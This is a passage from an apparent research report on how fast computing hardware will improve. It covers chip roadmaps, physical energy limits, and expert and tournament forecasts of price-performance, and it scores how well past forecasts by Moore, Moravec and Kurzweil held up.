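| A7 ("0.7 nm") | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 ("0.5 nm") | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 ("0.3 nm") | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

Imec projects that gate pitch will stop shrinking in about 2030, at 42 nm. The median in Epoch AI's model is the same year, but at a far smaller dimension. Density still rises in imec's projection because the cells get shorter, but only 3.2-fold in twelve years, which means it doubles about every seven years rather than every two as under Moore's law. Epoch AI cites a 2021 analysis in which Veedrac considers a 20- to 100-fold gain in density achievable. At imec's pace, even a 20-fold gain would take about 30 years.

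The other main roadmap is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), from the engineering association IEEE. Epoch AI notes that the 2022 edition expected the shrinking of chip dimensions to "saturate around 2028"; IEEE (2016) had given 2024. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reports the physical reasons given in the first edition. At smaller pitches the electrical contacts no longer fit between the gates, and in channels shorter than about 12 nm the gate starts to lose control of the current. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) gives its transistor chapter a 15-year horizon, which covers only the first fifth of the time to 2100. 大原 (2026), in *FinFETを超えるGAA構造の威力！ Samsung推進のMBCFETが実現する高性能チップの未来*, writes that engineers now seldom consult the IRDS because it is published so slowly, and use imec's chart instead.

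Imec has pushed back its dates too. The institute once expected the 0.2 nm generation by 2036, according to Bits&Chips, but its May 2026 roadmap puts it in about 2041. Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva* reports that the 0.3 nm generation slipped from 2035 to 2038 in little more than a year. Wccftech describes another imec chart that puts the first generation below 1 nm in 2034 instead of 2033. The dates in the later rows of the table are therefore best treated as the earliest plausible ones.

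Chip makers commit to plans only a few years ahead. TSMC, which makes most of the world's leading chips, plans to start producing its A14 chips in 2028 and two variants, A13 and A12, in 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動*. Compared with N2, A14 will run up to 15% faster at the same power or use up to 30% less power at the same speed. A13 will save another 6% of area. If every three-year generation cut power by 30%, better transistors alone would double a chip's energy efficiency about every six years.

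Higher transistor density also does not guarantee cheaper computing. According to industry estimates in a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and later rose. If that continues, gains in speed per dollar will have to come from better designs, cheaper production or lower profit margins.

### Stacking and larger packages

Once gates stop moving closer together, the remaining way to fit more transistors into the same area is to stack them. Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) circuits, which pair n-type and p-type transistors, currently side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) puts one on top of the other, which shortens the cell. In *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, imec expects this design to extend the roadmap to at least the A3 node.

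Published results show that CFETs, which stack one transistor on top of another, work in small numbers. Semiconductor Digest reports that TSMC has built an inverter, the simplest logic circuit, at the 48 nm gate pitch of today's chips. TSMC has since shown test circuits with about 1,000 transistors, compared with 336 billion in Nvidia's Rubin chip. In 2026, imec raised the share of working lower transistors in its test devices from 45% to 85%. At 85%, a circuit that needs 50 such transistors would work about once in 3,400 attempts if failures are independent.

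Imec's article of September 2026 still called A7 the most likely starting point for CFETs. Two months later its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, put their commercial use at 2036, in the 0.5 nm generation, according to 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). IBM has shown a stacked design that it hopes to produce within five years at the earliest, but no company has announced a date for mass production. The later date agrees better with past experience, since *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law* (Shalf, 2020) estimates that a new transistor takes about ten years to get from the laboratory to commercial production.

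By the same rule, the transistors after CFETs belong to the late 2030s or beyond. The last transistors on imec's roadmap have channels made of two-dimensional materials, which are only a few atoms thick. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that imec, ASML and TSMC made such transistors on standard production equipment, and that 94% of them worked. Their gates were 28 nm long and 50 nm apart, no closer together than in today's silicon chips, so the experiment is progress towards manufacture but does not yet provide a denser chip.

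Chipmakers can also stack whole circuits, which is easier. Huawei folds the logic of its Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip into layers and claims 53.5% more transistors per square millimetre, 凤凰网 reports. Imec wants to go further and bond layers for logic, memory and power supply. Semiconductor Engineering's *CMOS 2.0* describes the result as effectively one large die assembled vertically. The Asterisk essay forecast that advanced packaging and 3D designs would raise density at least tenfold by 2030. Imec's figures for logic cells show a 1.5-fold increase by then, about the same as Huawei claims for its chip.

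Larger packages are the surest route to a faster device because they need no new transistor. Intel aims for a trillion transistors in one package by 2030, according to I-Connect007's *Intel Demonstrates Breakthroughs in Next-Generation Transistor Scaling for Future Nodes*. That is three times as many as Rubin has. Two dies cost about twice as much as one and produce twice the heat, so adding dies makes each device faster but barely changes operations per dollar or per joule.

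Heat limits stacks more severely than flat packages. Two active layers send twice the heat through the same surface, and the lower layer has to cool through the upper one. Tom's Hardware names hotspots and rising thermal resistance as the main problems with imec's plan. In the long run, a stack can compute faster only if each operation uses less energy or engineers find better ways to remove heat.

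### The energy limit of conventional chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate the most operations per joule that CMOS chips can ever achieve. They count 4-bit operations, which need the least energy, and add up two costs:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × W × V²

The first term is the heat from switching transistors, and the second is the heat from charging the wires between them.

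| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Q, heat per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| N, transistors switched per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 |
| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| L, average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| W, wires charged per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The minimum of 30 switches comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. The circuit needs about 300 transistors, and in a typical chip a tenth of the transistors switch at any moment. The maximum allows for control circuits and other overheads. Wires in present chips are about five times as long as the gate pitch, so Ho and colleagues multiply the smallest and largest plausible pitches by five to estimate wire length. Their largest pitch is 38 nm, which is the IRDS forecast for 2037 and almost exactly imec's figure for 2038. Chips now run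 at about 0.7 volts. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor's on and off states would differ too little for reliable logic.

Leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are off, was negligible in nearly all cases. Ho and colleagues then drew values at random from these ranges many times, and the geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the limit could easily be 10¹⁵ or 2 × 10¹⁶.

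To compare this with the H100, they converted it to 16-bit arithmetic. A multiplier circuit's size grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 and got 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. They took this to mean there is an even chance that efficiency will stop improving before it reaches that level.

Rubin performs 2.2 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP per joule at its reported draw of roughly 1.8 kilowatts. That is 1.6 times as many as the H100 four years earlier, but still about 130 times below the central estimate of the limit. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the 32-bit energy efficiency of GPUs. At that rate, chips would reach the central estimate in the mid-2040s. TSMC's figures for A14 and the gain from the H100 to Rubin both suggest a doubling every six years, in which case chips would reach it in the late 2060s.

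Either date is well before 2100, so the limit matters for trends extended that far. If the 16-bit speed of AI chips kept growing at its past rate, it would increase about 10¹⁰-fold in 75 years. If energy efficiency improved 130-fold, the rest of the increase would have to come from using more power. A single device would then draw around 100 gigawatts, the output of about a hundred large nuclear reactors.

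Operations per dollar also have a ceiling, because electricity costs money even if chips become free. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price that Ho and colleagues use for American industry, a dollar buys 36 million joules. At the central estimate of the limit, this is enough for about 4 × 10²² operations at 8 bits. Over four years, an H100 performs 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar of its purchase price, so progress could raise this figure by a factor of at most about 6,000, or 30,000 if the limit is one standard deviation higher. Even the slowest of the GPU trends, extended to 2100, grows 50-million-fold. Reaching that level, or even the millionfold gain at which Cotra assumes progress will plateau, would require far cheaper electricity or a replacement for conventional CMOS.

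### The Landauer limit and what a kilowatt can buy

The estimate by Ho and colleagues applies to one technology. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a limit that applies to any computer that erases information. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, sets out the argument. A bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it puts it in the same state whichever it was in before. But the laws of physics never merge two different states of a closed system into one, so the difference must survive somewhere else, in the motion of the surrounding molecules. This raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Multiplying by the temperature T gives the heat:

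E = k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The Landauer minimum, the least energy needed to erase one bit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but this error is much smaller than their other uncertainties. They estimate that a real transistor switch needs about 10 to 350 times the Landauer minimum, because a switch operating at the limit would flip at random from thermal noise.

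A device that draws 1 kilowatt could erase at most 3.5 × 10²³ bits per second. Converting this to FLOP/s requires assuming how many bits each operation erases. The last row below uses 30, one for each transistor switch in the most efficient 4-bit multiplier.

| Case | 4-bit FLOP/s at 1 kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Rubin, scaled to 1 kilowatt | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| CMOS limit, central estimate | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| CMOS limit, one standard deviation either way | 9 × 10¹⁷ to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
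| Landauer limit, 30 bits erased per FLOP | 1.2 × 10²² |

Conventional chips thus have room for a roughly 240-fold gain at 4 bits, and a perfect machine that still erased its intermediate results could add another factor of 2,500. Shalf describes a long-term research goal of one attojoule (10⁻¹⁸ joules) per operation, which would give a 1-kilowatt device 10²¹ operations per second. He and Robert Leland surveyed possible successors to CMOS and found many candidates, but laboratories had not shown any of them to be an obvious successor.

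Reversible computing could in principle go below the Landauer limit. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 can come from three different pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs, so it need not produce the heat that comes from erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps. In practice, a reversible circuit has to move electric charge gradually and recover the energy that an ordinary chip discards at every switch. Ho and colleagues exclude such designs from their limit because these designs would require substantial changes to chips and are very hard to implement in digital CMOS. The transistor sequence in imec's roadmap, which runs to 2041, contains no reversible design.

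Optical computing has stronger results for single components than for whole processors. The Asterisk essay mentions an experimental IBM optical switch that operates 1,000 times faster than a transistor. But the channels that carry light must be hundreds of nanometres wide, so far fewer of them fit on a chip, and the essay calls all-optical computers speculative. Using light to move data is much closer to practical use. On Ho and colleagues' figures, sending one bit off a chip takes 1 to 10 picojoules, about as much energy as 7 to 70 operations on 16-bit numbers. Imec's roadmap brings optical connections into the chip package with A10, in about 2030. These connections would help a chip get closer to its peak speed but would not raise that peak.

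### Quantum limits

Quantum mechanics limits speed even for a computer that produces no heat. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, however it divides the energy among its parts. Lloyd applies this limit to one kilogram of matter, counting all its mass as energy through E = mc², and gets 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar bound, but Lloyd notes that critics said he misinterpreted the uncertainty principle in deriving it.

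These bounds do not constrain forecasts for this century. Nearly all the energy in a real computer is in the mass of its particles and does no computing, and a conventional chip uses billions of electrons to represent each bit. Even if each of Rubin's 4-bit operations counts as 300 transistor switches, the chip performs only about 10¹⁹ elementary operations per second. If speed doubled every 2.3 years, a one-kilogram device would reach Lloyd's bound in about 240 years.

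## What have experts and forecasting panels predicted?

Physical limits show how far conventional chips could improve, but not how quickly engineers will make those improvements or what buyers will pay. Some forecasters therefore rely on judgement, either from one analyst who weighs the evidence and draws a curve or from a panel that answers numerical questions. Most of these forecasts are of price-performance.

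### How judgement becomes a number

A single best guess doesn't show how sure a forecaster is, so organisers usually ask for percentiles. If the question is the price of a processor in 2050, a forecaster sets the 5th percentile so that they see a 5% chance of the actual price being lower, and the 50th so that they think a lower price and a higher one are equally likely.

The organiser then takes the panel's median answer for each percentile. One extreme answer barely moves a median, though it can dominate an average when the answers span several orders of magnitude. However, this method can hide disagreement between members, because the panel's range reflects how unsure a typical member is. If three forecasters give ranges of 1 to 2, 10 to 20 and 100 to 200, the panel's range is 10 to 20.

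Tournaments add prizes for accuracy, but organisers can't award a prize for a correct forecast about 2050 until the outcome is known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, list slow feedback on accuracy among the reasons tournaments suit such questions poorly. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to address this problem in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that FRI set questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050 so it could later test whether accuracy at one range correlates with accuracy at another. FRI also explored bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts, which an organiser can score without waiting for the outcome.

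### Cotra's curve

Ajeya Cotra, working alone at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast in 2020 how many operations a dollar of rented computing would buy. In her forecast, the price of computing halves every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold improvement. She started from NVIDIA's V100 chip, which rented for about $1 an hour, and assumed that programs used a third of its peak speed of 120 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That comes to about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. Her model predicted 4 × 10¹⁷ for 2025 and a ceiling of 10²⁴.

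Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with FRI, quotes Cotra's reasons. Computing prices had fallen more slowly between 2008 and 2018 than before, which Cotra thought probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change in the type of hardware, so she did not want to extrapolate from one slow decade to a period several times as long. A technical adviser also told her that the A100, NVIDIA's new chip of 2020, was more consistent with computing per dollar doubling every 2 to 2.5 years than every 3.5.

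Cotra's factor of six for chips designed around deep learning has two parts. Moving data accounted for about 70 to 80% of the cost of a GPU, and she thought keeping memory closer to the arithmetic units could cut total costs by a factor of about three. The other factor of two would come from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which developers have since done.

The plateau reflects what she could foresee for silicon. She wrote that she would bet on operations per dollar eventually passing it, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, through optical computing or another new technology. Her ceiling would already require a technology of this kind, because it is about 25 times the number of 8-bit operations that a dollar of electricity would buy if chips reached the central estimate of the CMOS energy limit.

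Cotra said the forecast was most solid to about 2040 and "substantially more murky and likely incorrect" after that. She considered the hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the numbers in her report, meaning that better evidence already existed. The chip industry publishes detailed technical forecasts, but she had not read them or interviewed a hardware expert.

She revised the starting point in August 2022, for three reasons:

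- The A100 gave two to three times as much computing per dollar as the V100.
- Large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used.
- Programs now used about half of peak speed instead of a third.

Together the three corrections multiply to a factor of between 6 and 13.5, and her new figure for 2025, 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, was 9.5 times the old one. Although none of the corrections concerns the future pace of progress, with a halving time of 2.5 years they bring forward every point after 2025 on the early part of the curve by about eight years. An error in the price of existing hardware can therefore matter as much as a modest error in the growth rate.

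### The tournament's hardware question

FRI's tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting contests) and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups that kept superforecasters and experts separate. Each group discussed its forecasts in writing and summarised the arguments.

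In Question 47, forecasters predicted the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of 1 GFLOPS (a billion FLOP/s) on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. About 30 superforecasters answered it. Between 14 and 21 experts answered the questions relevant to Cotra's model, and five or six of them specialised in AI. The forecasts therefore come from a small group that FRI had not chosen for its knowledge of chips.

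Hadshar converted the superforecasters' answers into total operations per dollar. The median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷, with a 90% range of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. The medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that the price of computing halves every 4.1 years. The optimistic ends of the two ranges imply a halving time of 2.6 years, and the pessimistic ends imply 7.5 years. No participant stated a halving time, so these figures are not percentiles from anyone's forecast of the rate of progress.

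The superforecasters' median halving time of 4.1 years means a tenfold fall in price in about 14 years. This agrees with AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), which found that the price of the cheapest 32-bit computing was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the preceding 25 years. Epoch AI's data on 470 GPUs gave a halving time of about 2.5 years, so the median was closer to AI Impacts' older, slower estimate.

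The teams that expected prices to stay high had many arguments:

- Progress had slowed since 2010, and one team cited the IEEE roadmap on the difficulties ahead.
- Physical limits, or limits to how far programs can run in parallel, could end the trend before a new technology was ready.
- A war over Taiwan could raise prices, and rebuilding chip production elsewhere could take decades.
- Demand for ever more efficient chips might weaken.
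- Designers might stop raising FLOP/s and improve memory instead.

On the other side, teams argued that prices had fallen unusually slowly in recent years and could return to the older trend. They also mentioned optical and quantum computing, three-dimensional circuits, and the use of advanced AI to design chips. One team considered catastrophes that would push people back to mechanical computing or pen and paper. Its members put the chance of such events at around 5%, so they concluded that these events should affect only the 95th percentile.

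The argument about weak demand has held up poorly, given how fast spending on AI chips has grown. The prediction that designers would stop raising FLOP/s was only partly right, since NVIDIA's speed per die has stalled for 32-bit arithmetic but not for 8-bit.

### Where the two forecasts differ

Part of the gap between 2.5 and 4.1 years exists because the two forecasts were for different questions. Hadshar notes that Cotra counted savings specific to machine learning, such as lower precision and more local memory, which the tournament's question left out. Without the factor of six for these savings, Cotra's 144-fold gain in about 20 years becomes a 24-fold gain, which means prices halve every 4.4 years. With that change, the two forecasts are nearly the same until about 2040. After that, they differ mostly over whether something like optical computing will cut prices substantially.

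The table shows how much operations per dollar would grow from 2025 if each halving time lasted.

| Forecast | Halving time (years) | Growth by 2050 | Growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, without the plateau | 2.5 | 1,000 | 10⁹ |
| Tournament, optimistic ends | 2.6 | 800 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Tournament, medians | 4.1 | 70 | 3 × 10⁵ |
| Tournament, pessimistic ends | 7.5 | 10 | 1,000 |

Cotra's trend without the plateau grows over 3,000 times as much by 2100 as the tournament's median, but the plateau removes most of that difference. The superforecasters' median, extended from 2024 to 2100, gives about 2.7 × 10²³ operations per dollar, roughly a quarter of Cotra's ceiling. Her revised figures for 2050 could be as much as 70 times higher than theirs, so the two forecasts disagree most in the middle of the century. The tournament's line after 2050 is an extrapolation, because FRI asked about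 nothing later.

Cotra's model uses the price of computing to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, which FRI defined as AI that makes world output grow by more than 15% in a year. The model takes the amount of computing required from several estimates based on biology, including the brain. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into the model, the chance that the necessary computing is affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the chance by 2100 fell from 78% to 60%. The biggest factor was that the superforecasters expected slower growth in spending on the largest training runs, though their forecasts of hardware prices also contributed.

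With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when FRI asked them directly, their median was 3.75%. They probably did not accept Cotra's estimates of the computing requirement, and some may have doubted that enough computing would lead to transformative AI at all. Their direct answers also need caution because they gave a 3% chance that such growth would occur by 2100, lower than their figure for 2070, even though an event cannot be less likely to happen by a later date.

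### How the tournament's forecasts have turned out

By July 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of current operations per dollar was already above both the superforecasters' 90% range for the end of 2024 and Cotra's revised figure for 2025. Both forecasts were too low, though Cotra's was closer.

According to the teams' notes, which Hadshar quotes, many forecasters took their starting price from an outdated Wikipedia article that the question linked to, so they predicted higher future prices than chip makers had already achieved. One team found that five of its eight members had used faulty data and wrote that "the team forecast is also faulty". Although discussion had uncovered the mistake, the forecasts still went into the panel's median.

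The starting price was wrong, but the halving time may still be right. If forecasters overstated the 2024 and 2050 prices by the same factor, the halving time would still be 4.1 years. If they overstated only the 2024 price, the true price would have to fall less to reach their 2050 figure, so the halving time would be longer.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* has since scored 38 early questions with known outcomes, out of the tournament's 172, but gives no result for the price of 1 GFLOPS at the end of 2024. Scoring that question requires choosing a numerical precision. At $34,000, an H100 costs 51 cents per GFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic, 3.4 cents at 16 bits and 1.7 cents at 8 bits. The highest of these prices is 30 times the lowest, while the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024 spans a factor of about four. The choice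 of chip also matters, since a consumer graphics card can be much cheaper per GFLOPS than a data-centre GPU.

On the other questions, individual forecasters scored no better than two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The panel's median was about one standard deviation more accurate than its individual members, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. FRI attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

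The panel was too pessimistic about some technologies and too optimistic about others. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it that July. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the early questions and their views on risks by 2100, so the early scores give little reason to prefer one side's long-range risk forecasts over the other's.

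### Metaculus and the speed of a single device

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a probability distribution, which the site combines with others into a community forecast. Its hardware questions cover shorter periods than the tournament's. In Metaculus' *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop of computing* (2018), 47 people gave a median of $26.50 for that year, with half of the probability between about $17 and $42. Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous", so it did not score the forecasts.

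Another question asked for the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2030, in the 64-bit test that TOP500 uses. Metaculus' *What will the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer* (2021) shows a median of 49.9 exaFLOPS from 53 forecasters, with quartiles of 20 and 114. LineShine, the leader in November 2026, reaches 2.198 exaFLOPS. To match the median, the record would have to double about every nine and a half months until June 2030, and even the lower quartile requires a ninefold gain. A machine with about 220,000 of AMD's planned MI430X chips could reach the median at 80% of peak speed, so the obstacle would be finding a buyer for that much 64-bit speed.

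Metaculus' *What will be the relative performance of a $400 GPU* (2024) is the nearest thing to a forecast of speed per device. Forecasters predicted how an NVIDIA card at that price in December 2030 will compare with the RTX 4060, a consumer card from 2023. Their median forecast is 2.4 times the performance, or a doubling about every six years, with quartiles of 1.8 and 3.3. Only six people had answered, and a forecast for consumer cards may not apply to AI chips.

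Cotra, FRI's tournament and these Metaculus questions do not forecast how fast a single device will be after 2050. The tournament's halving times can be used to estimate a speed for 2050, assuming that a device still costs $34,000 then and that 16-bit speed per dollar grows from the H100's level in 2024 at the rates the superforecasters implied. The device would reach about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with the median halving time, 10¹⁸ with the optimistic one and 10¹⁶ with the pessimistic one. Rubin already reaches 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

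## How accurate were earlier forecasts?

Most forecasts made between the 1960s and the 2000s can now be checked because their dates have passed, while those from the 2022 tournament are only a few years old. Dividing the predicted value by the actual one gives a simple score for each older forecast, so a score of 10 means the forecast was ten times too high. The score depends on numerical precision, which few of these forecasters stated, and on inflation, since $4,000 in 1999 had the buying power of about $6,000 in 2019.

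### Moore's two forecasts

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, predicted how many components per chip would give the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of one package over more of them, but it also makes a defect more likely. The best number was 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year, so Moore predicted about 1,000 for 1970 and 65,000 for 1975. He drew this trend line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*.

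Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports that the decade produced nine doublings instead of ten, so Moore's forecast was about double the actual figure. That is very good for a ten-year forecast based on five data points. The comparison may slightly overstate its accuracy, because Moore's later chart shows the most complex chips of each year, while his forecast was for the chips that were cheapest per component.

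Moore lowered his forecast of the growth rate ten years later. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) divided the past growth into three parts. Yearly doubling since 1959 implied 65,000 times as many components per chip. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had raised density about 32-fold, for a combined factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer circuits and layouts that wasted less space.

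He expected the first two parts to continue. The third was nearly exhausted, because the newest memory chips already packed their components almost edge to edge, and he thought it could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980, and that chips would have several million components within ten years.

The first one-megabit memory chips came out around 1985. They used a transistor and a capacitor for each bit, or about 2 million components. Intel's 386 processor, released the same year, had 275,000 transistors. Moore's forecast was within a factor of about two for memory, the kind of chip he had analysed, and about ten times too high for processors. If he had kept to yearly doubling, he would have predicted 67 million components.

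### Clock speeds and the first exaflop

Forecasts of clock speed did much worse. The chip industry's 2001 roadmap projected 6.7 gigahertz for 2007 and nearly 29 gigahertz for 2016. In June 2001, Intel announced that its new experimental transistors would make possible a billion-transistor processor running at about 20 gigahertz in 2007.

Intel's forecast was accurate for transistor counts but too high for clock speeds. One of its server processors passed a billion transistors in 2006, but its fastest desktop chips still ran below 4 gigahertz in 2007 because Dennard scaling had ended.

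Supercomputers avoided this limit for a while by adding processors. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, found that speeds on the TOP500 list had grown tenfold every 3.7 years since 1993. Roadrunner, the fastest machine on the list in June 2008, reached 1.026 petaFLOPS at 64-bit precision. At that rate of growth, the first exaflop machine would have arrived in mid-2019.

The American machine Frontier reached 1.1 exaFLOPS in 2022, three years later than forecast. By mid-2022 the trend line had already reached 6.2 exaFLOPS, more than five times Frontier's speed. The gap has since widened. The same line gives about 100 exaFLOPS for November 2026, roughly 44 times the speed of LineShine, the current leader.

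Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the growth in the number of processors might soon conflict with limits on energy, cooling and space. They also cited a 2004 study in which Erik DeBenedictis expected heat to become the main problem for very parallel machines in 10 to 20 years. Both warnings proved correct, although neither included a revised growth rate.

### Brain-scale computing for $1,000

The roboticist Hans Moravec made such forecasts for three decades. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in 1974 he put the brain's computing power at a trillion operations per second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach this speed in ten years by connecting a million Intel processors, but no one started one. By the end of the 1970s, he expected a supercomputer to reach it in about 20 years, given the level of effort that weapons laboratories received.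 The fastest machines of 1998 could do a few trillion instructions per second, so the hardware arrived about when he had predicted.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec raised his estimate of the computing speed needed to match the human brain to ten trillion operations per second. He predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The supercomputer prediction came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations per second.

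*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) raised the estimate again, to 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec expected home computers to reach this speed before 2030 and assumed that such machines would make economic sense at about $1,000. The estimate had grown tenfold in a decade, but his forecast date for a cheap machine hardly moved because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected in 1988.

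Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, set a higher target and an earlier date in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) quotes his claim that by 2019 a $4,000 computer, in 1999 dollars, would match the brain at "20 million billion calculations per second", which is 2 × 10¹⁶. According to indi.ca's *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong*, the timeline in the same book gives the price as $1,000. A 1999 review, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, also gives $1,000 but puts the date between 2020 and 2025.

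Consumer graphics cards are the fairest test of these forecasts because they offer more 32-bit arithmetic per dollar than data-centre chips. The comparison below uses NVIDIA's specifications for two of these cards. The 4-bit figures are dense ratings, and the older card's 4-bit figure counts operations on whole numbers.

| Card | Year | List price | 32-bit operations per second | 4-bit operations per second |
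|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | 2020 | $699 | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | $1,999 | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |

These prices leave out the rest of the computer, and buyers often paid more than the list price, so the comparison favours the forecasters.

Moravec's 1988 target for a $1,000 machine was met at least ten years early, since the RTX 3080 was three times as fast as he required, even at 32 bits. The RTX 5090 met his 1998 target in 2025. It performs just over 10¹⁴ operations per second at 32 bits, and its list price is about $1,000 in 1998 dollars.

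This treats a floating-point operation as equal to an instruction. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* warns that the two units are not directly comparable and uses a rough rule taken from past machines:

MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

By this rule, Moravec's target is only 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which the RTX 3080 reached in 2020. But the rule comes from older computers, and a graphics card reaches its peak only on highly parallel work. A home computer's main processor still falls far short of 100 million MIPS, so under a stricter reading, the forecast has not yet been met.

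Moravec's graph was a little too optimistic, according to an earlier check. Grace (2015) calculated that it implied a price of about $1 per GFLOPS in 2015, when the market price was about $3.

Kurzweil's forecast was too high at any numerical precision. A year after his deadline, $6,000 (about $4,000 in 1999 dollars) bought eight or nine RTX 3080s. Together they could perform 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 32 bits, about 80 times slower than he forecast, or 4 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits, five times slower. At the timeline's price of $1,000, both shortfalls are four times as large. In 2025, $4,000 in 1999 dollars still bought only a fiftieth of the forecast speed at 32 bits and a third at 4 bits.

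Kurzweil later moved the date by a year and halved the target. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* lists 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2020. Compared with the RTX 3080 graphics card, that forecast was about 230 times too high at 32 bits and 15 times too high at 4 bits.

Some forecasts in Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, are not yet due. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected spending on computation to reach a trillion dollars a year by 2030, and the world to produce 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ calculations per second of new computing power each year in the early 2030s. The lower figure is equivalent to 10¹⁴ calculations per second per dollar. In 2025, AI chips provided about 10¹¹ per dollar at 8 bits, based on Epoch AI's figures. If that continues to grow by 49% a year, it will reach 10¹⁴ in about 2042.

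His forecast of the total is closer, because buyers are spending much more. The AI chips sold in 2025 had a combined speed of about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, and at 2.5-fold growth a year, annual sales would pass 10²⁶ FLOP/s in 2034 or 2035. At the current rate of improvement, his forecast of 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in the mid-2040s would be about 300 million times too high.

### The 2008 emulation dates

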